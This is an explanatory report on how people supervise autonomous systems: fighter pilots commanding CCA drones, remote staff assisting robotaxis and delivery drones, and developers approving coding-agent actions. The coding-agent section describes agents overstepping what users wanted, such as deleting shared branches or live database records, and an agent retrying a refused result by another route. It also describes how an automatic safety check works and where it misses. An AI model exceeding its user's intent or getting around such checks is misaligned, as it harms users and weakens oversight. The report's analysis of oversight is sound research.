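A fighter pilot who commands drones has to make decisions about them while flying an aircraft. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets designed to fight alongside crewed ones. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the Air Force has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. The Air Force hopes to field them around the end of the decade and to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to command them from the air.

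Concern about workload predates these aircraft. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes a report in which Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, argued that teamwork with people would matter more to the drones' success than their weapons or sensors. She wanted operators involved early in development and wanted designers to make sure pilots could direct the drones in a chaotic fight without becoming overwhelmed.

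Recent trials have shown that much of the technology works. In 2025, Air Force pilots flew combat manoeuvres with two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in Florida. In January 2026, Fletcher reported in *Military Times* that Navy F-35 pilots in a simulator had used touchscreen tablets to command several drones at once and strike targets. In October, an F-22 pilot directed a prototype of the FQ-44 in flight during simulated combat, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. The pilot gave tactical orders, and the drone turned them into tasks and manoeuvres, much as it would with a play.

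Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that several of the drones flew in formation and carried out air-combat tactics against opponents beyond visual range. Such coordination could spare a pilot from positioning each drone, though the pilot still has to know what the group is about to do.

These were all demonstrations, and completing one doesn't show how much attention the pilot had left. Fletcher's report of the Navy exercise gives no workload measurements. A useful test would compare pilots with and without drones, record how quickly they respond to a surprise, and count the threats and radio calls they miss. It should also include a drone that proposes attacking the wrong target, to identify pilots who approve everything.

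Most of the effort on controls has gone into tablets, which are probably quicker and cheaper to add and revise than a fighter's own displays. But a pilot has to look down at a tablet and take a hand off the flight controls, and hitting the right spot on a screen is difficult in a hard turn. The pilot may also have to match a drone on the tablet to a contact on the aircraft's main display. Engineers could instead show both on the cockpit's own display and put common orders on the stick or throttle. A trial could settle which approach works better by timing pilots as they give the same orders with each set of controls during a demanding mission.

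Trevithick writes that it is unclear how many drones the Air Force expects one person to manage. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. If a pilot can spare 15 seconds of each minute from flying, watching for threats and talking on the radio, three drones would get 5 seconds each, and eight would get less than 2. One order can cover several drones, but if two of them need decisions about different targets, the pilot has to respond to each separately. Even without an aircraft of their own to fly, the pilots who supervised inspection drones on FleetScape's virtual table were less aware of each drone's status with 10 drones than with 5.

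In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that "a massive cognitive load" was overwhelming military operators in general in real time. About the drones, he said that pilots would need fairly simple, intuitive decisions, and that connecting all the data risked giving people more than they could absorb. His warning is good evidence that the Air Force doesn't consider the problem solved, but it is an official's judgement rather than a measurement.

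Cropsey wants an interface like a phone, complex inside but easy to use. That simplicity would help with routine orders, but it could also hide a doubtful classification or a failed IFF reply. The pilot would then have no more reason to refuse a request to fire than the Patriot crews had.

### What each remedy gives up

An operator can keep some authority by using it earlier. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, routes along which friendly aircraft can fly home under extra protection. A commander can spend 20 minutes planning a corridor instead of 12 seconds judging one aircraft. Before take-off, a pilot could limit a drone to a certain area, a type of target and a period of time. Both the commander and the pilot give up some freedom to judge each case as it comes. After the commander has planned a corridor, an enemy might use it, or a friendly pilot might have to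 leave it.

A limit also needs a clear rule for removing it. Before the F/A-18 shooting, the launchers were on standby, a limit set in advance, but one order removed it. Neither the order nor the procedure required the officer to confirm that a missile would launch. If a single command both lifts a limit and allows the machine to act, the operator loses the second check that the limit was supposed to provide.

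Slowing the machine can give the operator time to think. A car travelling at 30 metres per second reaches an obstacle 120 metres ahead in 4 seconds, but at 15 metres per second it takes 8. A drone can often hover while the operator decides. An air-defence crew can't slow an incoming missile, but they can delay their own shot, which might have saved the Tornado. Waiting may leave them no time to fire again if the first interceptor misses. If a higher headquarters has to approve the shot, the crew also lose the authority to fire on their own.

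Earlier detection avoids this loss. If the radar in the invented example found the missile 15 seconds sooner, the operator would have 27 seconds instead of 12, without giving up any authority. But this requires a better sensor or one placed further forward, and neither helps against a missile launched from nearby.

Another option is to narrow the machine's task. Patriot could act automatically against ballistic missiles but need approval to fire at anything that might be an aircraft. A drone wingman could carry sensors or jam enemy signals while the pilot made every decision about weapons. Commanders would lose some of what the machine can do, and a battery that waited for approval would be more exposed to real anti-radiation missiles. Narrowing the task protects people only if the machine correctly recognises what falls within it. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shooting were already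 in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

Sometimes the only practical option is to let the machine act by itself. If ten missiles arrive together, an operator with 12 seconds has only 1.2 seconds for each. Hawley accepts that such an attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who supervise too closely could become overwhelmed and hold the system back. The operator then gives up the veto over individual shots but can still decide when and where to allow automatic fire. A Patriot operator would check for friendly aircraft before switching to automatic, and switch back before the aircraft return.

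## How do driverless cars and delivery drones share remote staff?

A driverless taxi that meets something confusing can usually stop and wait for advice. Most cars need no advice most of the time, so one group of people can serve a whole fleet. Companies call this service remote assistance. A person in an office gives the car information or a suggestion, and the car's own software still does the driving.

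### From a question to an answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how their remote staff work. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. Motional's reply describes the steps most clearly. When one of its cars comes across unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, it stops and sends details of the scene and a proposed plan to a centre in Las Vegas. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again just before it moves, and stays where it is if something is in the way. If the advice doesn't solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone out to it.

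Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, draws its remote agents from a general pool instead of giving each one particular cars to watch. Software matches each request with a free agent who is qualified for that kind of question, and the agent then returns to the pool. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others need a path around an obstacle. In its letter, Waymo says that advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies.

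A specialised US team deals with collisions, police and tow trucks. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

A Waymo agent does less than a supervisor in the usual sense, because she neither sets the car's goal nor monitors its progress. The car initiates contact, and she sees only the problems it sends her. Nobody expects her to catch errors the car misses, which was the job of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

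All seven companies stress that the car decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But if a car won't move until remote staff answer, their advice is also permission, an arrangement called management by consent.

### Driving from a distance

A remote driver steers and brakes over a data link. She can drive only one car at a time, a fan-out of 1, and any delay on the link affects every correction she makes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in that time.

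Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road. When Waymo wrote to the senator, it had never used the tool outside training. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, but the person using the tool chooses when the car moves, which is a little more than advising it.

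The table summarises what the companies told the senator or his staff.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a plan | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
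| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive slowly as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise; inch a stopped car off a fast road | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States | 333 at worst |

Markey's report treats the spread in these delays as a serious risk. That seems right for remote driving, but much less so for a stopped car waiting for advice. An extra tenth of a second hardly adds to the time that car waits for a free agent to be found and to understand the scene. The companies published much less about this longer wait, and Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average, which doesn't show how long the worst waits are.

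### Forty-three cars per agent

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo also keeps its exact staffing ratio confidential, but the ratio can be estimated from figures in its *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. By that summer, Entrepreneur was reporting nearly 4,000 cars, which would be about 57 per agent if the number of agents had not changed.

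The ratio of about 43 cars per agent isn't a fan-out, because the agents don't monitor the cars, and some of the 3,000 are presumably parked or charging at any moment. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) makes it sound like one by describing the 70 agents as "overseeing" the fleet.

The same figures limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy agents around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. In that week, Waymo's cars make about 400,000 trips and drive about 4 million miles, or about ten miles per trip, including driving without passengers. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of only 106 seconds on each trip, far too little for them to be secretly driving the cars. They would still have time to answer one or two questions on every trip, so the companies' refusal to publish the real number matters.

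### One pool for 600 cars

Aviation researchers call a shared staff pool m:N supervision, in which *m* people serve *N* vehicles. In the simplest version, any free person takes the next request.

Take an illustrative fleet of 600 cars. Each car sends one request every two hours, and each request takes a minute. The average number of busy people is

600 cars × 0.5 requests per hour × 1/60 hour = 5.

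Five people on duty would not be enough, however. Requests come unevenly, and idle time in a quiet minute can't be used in a busy one, so the queue would keep growing. The next table uses a standard formula that the engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests come independently and at random, and that a few take much longer than a minute.

| Staff for 600 cars | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
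|---|---|---|
| 6, each with their own 100 cars | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 6 in one pool | 59% | 35 seconds |
| 7 in one pool | 32% | 10 seconds |
| 8 in one pool | 17% | 3 seconds |

Pooling the same six people cuts the average wait from five minutes to 35 seconds, because no car has to wait for one busy person while someone else is free. Adding two more people nearly eliminates the wait.

If something affects all the cars at once and each sends a request every 20 minutes, the average load becomes 600 × 3 × 1/60 = 30 people. Eight people can answer 8 requests a minute while 30 arrive, so the queue at first grows by 22 cars a minute. It then grows more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. After ten minutes, about 170 cars are waiting. If the disruption continues, the number levels off at around 440, and each car waits about 54 minutes for an agent, roughly a thousand times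 the average wait before the request rate rose sixfold.

Erlang's formula fails here because it assumes independent requests, and these are correlated. The shared pool of staff worked well as long as some cars needed little help while others needed a lot.

### San Francisco in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo says the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request, which usually happens promptly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and slow replies added to the congestion.

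At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the fleet handled the outage fairly well at first but sent more and more requests as it went on into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the December power outage, but according to Waymo's filing, only 829 cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The larger figure must count stoppages rather than cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) puts it at nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each, so some cars stopped more than once.

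If the 1,600 stoppages had been spread evenly over those 11 hours, there would have been about 2.4 a minute. At one minute of an agent's time each, they would have kept two or three people busy, which could not have overwhelmed a worldwide pool of about 70. So the requests probably came in a much shorter burst, took much longer than usual, or far outnumbered the long stoppages. Some cars may also have stopped only because another car was blocking them. Checking the 600-car example would require the number of requests in each hour and the number of agents on duty. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars.

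Emergency services also had to wait. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to that line. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. A state law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

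Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" more than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the software determined how many requests for help the cars sent and whether they would move without an answer. Missy Cummings, whose work on operator wait times anticipated this kind of queue, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that remote assistance needs regulation.

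After the outage, Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the confirmation requests its cars send to remote staff, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It began giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Waymo told the city that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

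A second mass stall, after fireworks on 4 July 2026, had partly different causes. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) describes dozens of cars stuck in gridlock, several of them with flat batteries. Having more remote agents would not have recharged those cars, and there is no good evidence that a backlog of requests caused this stall.

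### Twelve delivery drones each

Delivery drones are at an earlier stage. A NASA-sponsored working group is trying to determine how few people can safely oversee a growing number of aircraft. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026), one subgroup is building large simulations to estimate when a person must intervene, and another is working on how remote crew members should divide tasks and hand aircraft over to each other. A handoff might happen before landing, after a mechanical failure, or when the airspace fills up.

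In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, NASA researchers Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson studied the workload of one operator in such a team. They simulated food deliveries in San Diego, with each pilot supervising 12 drones. Twice in each 15-minute run, a temporary no-fly zone closed part of a route, and the pilot had to redirect the two or four drones it affected. In half the runs, software suggested new routes but did not account for hills. Because of the pandemic, pilots watched by video link and told a researcher which commands to enter.

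The researchers then tried to predict whether a pilot would rate each kind of workload above or below the median. Their best models were right 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for time pressure and 64% for frustration, compared with about 50% for guessing. How long a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict all four. This fits Cummings and Mitchell's emphasis on how long operators need to reorient themselves.

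These results are tentative because they come from ten pilots, and the researchers chose the best of many combinations of measurements, which tends to make a model look better than it is. The researcher at the controls also took on part of each pilot's workload. Although the scenario assumed a wider team, each pilot kept the same 12 drones throughout. Chandarana and colleagues propose that software could one day detect an overloaded operator and suggest lending some drones to a colleague, but they did not test this.

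Since 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) rules for small drones, known as Part 107, have required each pilot to fly only one drone at a time and keep it in sight. The FAA can waive either requirement, but it does not waive the line-of-sight requirement for companies that carry other people's goods for pay. These companies have instead needed an air-carrier certificate and exemptions.

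In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and step in when necessary. The final rule could change those duties, so a company has to plan its staffing around the rules currently in force. In February 2026, one of the working group's subgroups was still identifying gaps in the rules for these flights.

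### Arriving without context

Pooled staff answer quickly because any of them can take the next request, but whoever takes it has seen nothing of what came before. According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out, but nobody was hurt.

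Markey's report uses this case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The criticism seems fair, because although a car can reject advice to drive into a cyclist that its sensors detect, this one requested help because it couldn't reliably identify what was in front of it, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Two other possible factors raised in the report, a slow connection and the lack of a US driving licence, seem unlikely to have contributed, because the agent was in the United States and the stop arms were still out when the car moved.

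Someone who had followed the car down the street might have answered correctly, but context doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since five human drivers passed the same bus. A cheaper improvement would be to show the agent the previous half-minute of video and require a second opinion before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves again.

A pool can also hide a pattern. If one person looked after all the cars in a district, four questions about dark traffic signals would probably make her suspect a power cut. In a pool, four people may each see one dark signal, answer the question and move on. Bryant Walker Smith, commenting on the San Francisco outage for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean freeing certain cars first, which is difficult when the system treats each car as independent, so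 a person or some software has to look at the whole queue.

Drone operators could keep more context by staying with their own aircraft and handing over only when overloaded, but each handoff takes time. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to brief a colleague on a drone. If the drone needs 60 seconds of work, handing it over saves her 40 seconds. If it needs only 15, she loses 5 seconds when she is already overloaded, and also takes up her colleague's time.

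### Staff for the worst hour

In the illustrative fleet, eight people are enough on an ordinary day, but the surge needs more than 30. If a company kept 36 on duty, they would be busy about 14% of the time. They would not have to watch a screen for faults, since requests come to them, but they would get little practice. The company would also be paying 28 extra people to cover an hour that may come once a year.

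Calling in reserves is cheaper, but 170 cars are already waiting after ten minutes. Staff who normally serve other cities can respond faster, and a power cut in San Francisco doesn't create questions in Phoenix. This advantage of a worldwide pool was not enough in December, and it doesn't help when a software fault affects every city at once.

Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available, bring in more people or move requests to another centre. Taking cars out of service before a queue builds up reduces the number of new requests. But cars with passengers still have to finish their trips, and other riders lose their transport on a night when the trains may have stopped too.

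One answer could also serve many cars, as one play serves many drones. An agent could confirm once that the traffic signals in a district are out, and 200 cars could act on it. In the 600-car example, the usual eight people could then handle work that would otherwise need 30. But a wrong answer would also mislead all 200 cars instead of just one.

Without any of these measures, the outcome depends on what a vehicle does when nobody replies. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. Such a stop may be safe for one truck, but hundreds of taxis stopping in traffic lanes can keep an ambulance from getting through. A delivery drone can't hover for 54 minutes, so it needs a landing place or a route home that it can use without permission.

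## What happens when people supervise software agents?

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes code, runs it and uses other software to finish a task. If it gets no reply from its supervisor, it can wait, usually with no harm beyond the delay, whereas a delivery drone has to land somewhere. The greater risk is that the developer supervising the agent, who may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day, approves something harmful.

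### A developer with three agents

Suppose a developer is supervising three agents. She uses ordinary language to tell one to add an export button to a website, another to fix a login fault, and the third to write tests. The agents read files, edit code and run it. Then the first asks for permission to delete a folder. The second asks whether to lock an account after five failed logins, a question about the product that only she can answer. The third reports that it has finished, and she has to judge whether its tests check anything useful.

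Permission requests are a form of management by consent. The developer can usually switch them off for some or all commands. The agent then acts unless she interrupts it. This is close to management by exception, except that she has no set time in which to veto an action.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run software agents in parallel, half of them research interns. Most ran two to four agents at once, most commonly three. They typically started another agent because they were waiting for the first. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. Agents sometimes sat idle because nobody had noticed their questions, the same kind of delay that dominated Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. Eleven participants divided the work so that agents would not change the same files. One had found that sorting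 out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Developers can't realistically read everything their agents produce. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code, found that each instruction leads to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute, one agent's output would take about ten minutes to read per instruction. Developers therefore have to choose what to look at, and permission requests partly determine what they see.

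### One dangerous command

People who have approved many requests may stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people still notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

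The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, which is meant to replace most permission requests, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that the testers let through, and the testers stopped 6 that the check let through. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
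|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester after the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check allowed, compared with about 15% of those it stopped. This suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch, although six cases are too few to be sure.

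Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have approved quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Breaks and shorter sessions might bring the rejection rate back up to only about 17%.

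The study probably underestimates how well working developers would do. The testers were dealing with someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who sees the name of her company's customer database in a command has a reason to stop that the testers lacked. Anthropic also makes the product that did well. It does not report a false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, these limits seem unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

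### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second language model checks a coding agent's riskier actions, such as running system commands or fetching web pages. The agent can read files and edit code inside its project without a check. The second model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons through any action it flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick judgement wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the reasoning step reduced that to 0.4%.

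When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent retry once without interrupting the developer.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Its designers removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the model to make a bad decision. This is the opposite of agent transparency. In Anthropic's tests, the model did worse when it also received the agent's messages and command results.

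The check also has a serious weakness. When Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some changes as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

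However, few people seem to review that carefully. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests bypassed. Nearly half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a standing rule that allows some commands without a request. Billings expected pilots to find ways around tasks that existed only to keep them attentive, and developers have apparently done the same, so for many of them the check doesn't replace any human review.

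Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The comparison also relied on a language model to judge harm and excluded sessions that the system had not flagged.

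### Rejecting plans but approving commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people click through permission requests by reflex. The low rejection rate isn't enough to show this, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The dangerous commands that testers approved are better evidence of this.

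A plan is also easier to judge than a permission request. The developer sees the plan before the work starts, while she is still thinking about the task, and can compare it with what she wants. If she rejects it, she can easily get a better one. A permission request often arrives while she is busy with something else, may show a command whose effects are hard to work out, and stalls the task if she refuses it.

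The study of 400,000 sessions suggests a further reason. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A plan therefore requires judgement about something the developer is already deciding, while a permission request sends back a detail that she has delegated. (A language model classified these decisions, so the percentages are approximate.)

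This is a good argument for moving questions, including the one about locking accounts, into the plan. The agent could also list what it will change, what it will leave alone and which steps nobody can undo. But an irreversible step still needs its own check after the plan is approved. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan in the same words would probably have been approved. If a person does the checking, the request for approval should describe the consequence: "This deletes branches that colleagues may be using."

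Asking people to set all the limits in advance may not work well either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automatic review by a model, and rules that participants wrote about acceptable consequences. The participants' rules stopped less overreach than either of the other two methods. Writing a good rule requires foreseeing what the agent will try, which is difficult because the agent works out the steps as it goes. That same ability is what makes delegation useful.

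Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired of the requests. Refusals can also be ambiguous. A developer who rejects a command may object to that command or to the whole approach, and an agent that receives only a "no" may try to reach the same result another way. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting the command or the approach.

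Developers can review code after an agent writes it, but a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in that code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single type of action was enough to count and it could be a fairly harmless one. It is more worrying that developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy use of agents may explain both the knowledge and the approvals, but the result gives little reason to think that warnings alone would help.

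### Approving less, interrupting more

Developers who switch off permission requests may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

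Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in to correct it. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users have simply stopped watching, but the evidence for active monitoring is indirect. Longer turns give users more chances to interrupt, so experienced users may not be interrupting more often per action. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical of the same figures, pointing out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

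People most often interrupted an agent to give it missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The interruption rate therefore measures how involved people are, but it is weak evidence of whether they catch dangerous actions in time. They often have little time to do so, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. A developer who spends a minute on one agent can miss another's entire turn.

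The arrangement is mixed-initiative in practice because the agent also stops to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to request clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, a kind of question people seem to answer well. Stopping protects the user only when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, so it does not help when the agent confidently misreads an instruction.

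### More agents without more control

Long and colleagues drew on their interviews to build a display, also called ParallelPilot, meant to help developers notice agents' questions and keep track of windows. Its planner divides the work, warns when two tasks would change the same file, and suggests an order. A log records what each agent has done and keeps a short summary. A dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer, and a waiting agent's card blinks. The developer still talks to each agent in its own window.

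Sixteen Microsoft employees tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each person worked on two small projects of six tasks each, one with ParallelPilot and one without. They had up to 20 minutes per project, and the order varied. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Average per person | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
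|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control over the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The rate of completed tasks rose by 63%, and people supervised about one more agent at the peak. They also reported noticing much sooner when an agent needed them. The small gains in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant. With 16 people, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest improvement, but those gains were clearly much smaller than the gain in awareness.

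Participants' explanations help explain the difference. The dashboard showed when an agent was stuck, but not whether an agent that looked busy had chosen a sensible approach. One participant tended to keep moving forward and was less likely to ask follow-up questions. Others had found their old bookkeeping useful because going from window to window to work out what each agent had done refreshed their memory of the work. One described the change as "giving up my internal representation". This resembles the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found under full automation.

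The 63% figure has limits. Participants didn't have to review or merge the code, and the researchers checked only that each completed task had produced a corresponding change. As in the fan-out experiments, an agent that efficiently built the wrong thing could count as productive. If reviewing the code takes five minutes per task, finishing tasks faster may mostly leave more code waiting for the developer to review. The trial also tested the whole package at once, so much of the gain that people would naturally credit to the dashboard may have come from the planner's advice. Both versions of the work were short, so the results may not apply to a developer who returns to an agent after lunch, having forgotten far more than one who looked away for two minutes.

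Long and colleagues conclude that a summary should link directly to the code and the decisions behind it. They also suggest varying the detail by task, so that a change to a database's structure gets more of the developer's attention than a corrected typo.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem extends beyond displays because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent has to follow a large, fast stream of information, understand the task like an expert and foresee what each action might do. But because the agent does the work, she gets fewer chances to look for evidence, question assumptions and solve problems herself. As a result, the abilities she needs to oversee it decline, much as in Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

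Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the company counts the approval as success, training may reward plans that are easy to approve instead of plans that are right. The worry is reasonable given how often people approve commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of all commands and 86% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's users and testers did. About 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands would still be dangerous, so the company would learn almost nothing about safety from a person's approval.

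They answer three alternative views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent needs authority to act, while a search engine only returns something to read, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Anthropic's experienced users did change how they supervised, although nobody has measured whether they got better at catching mistakes.

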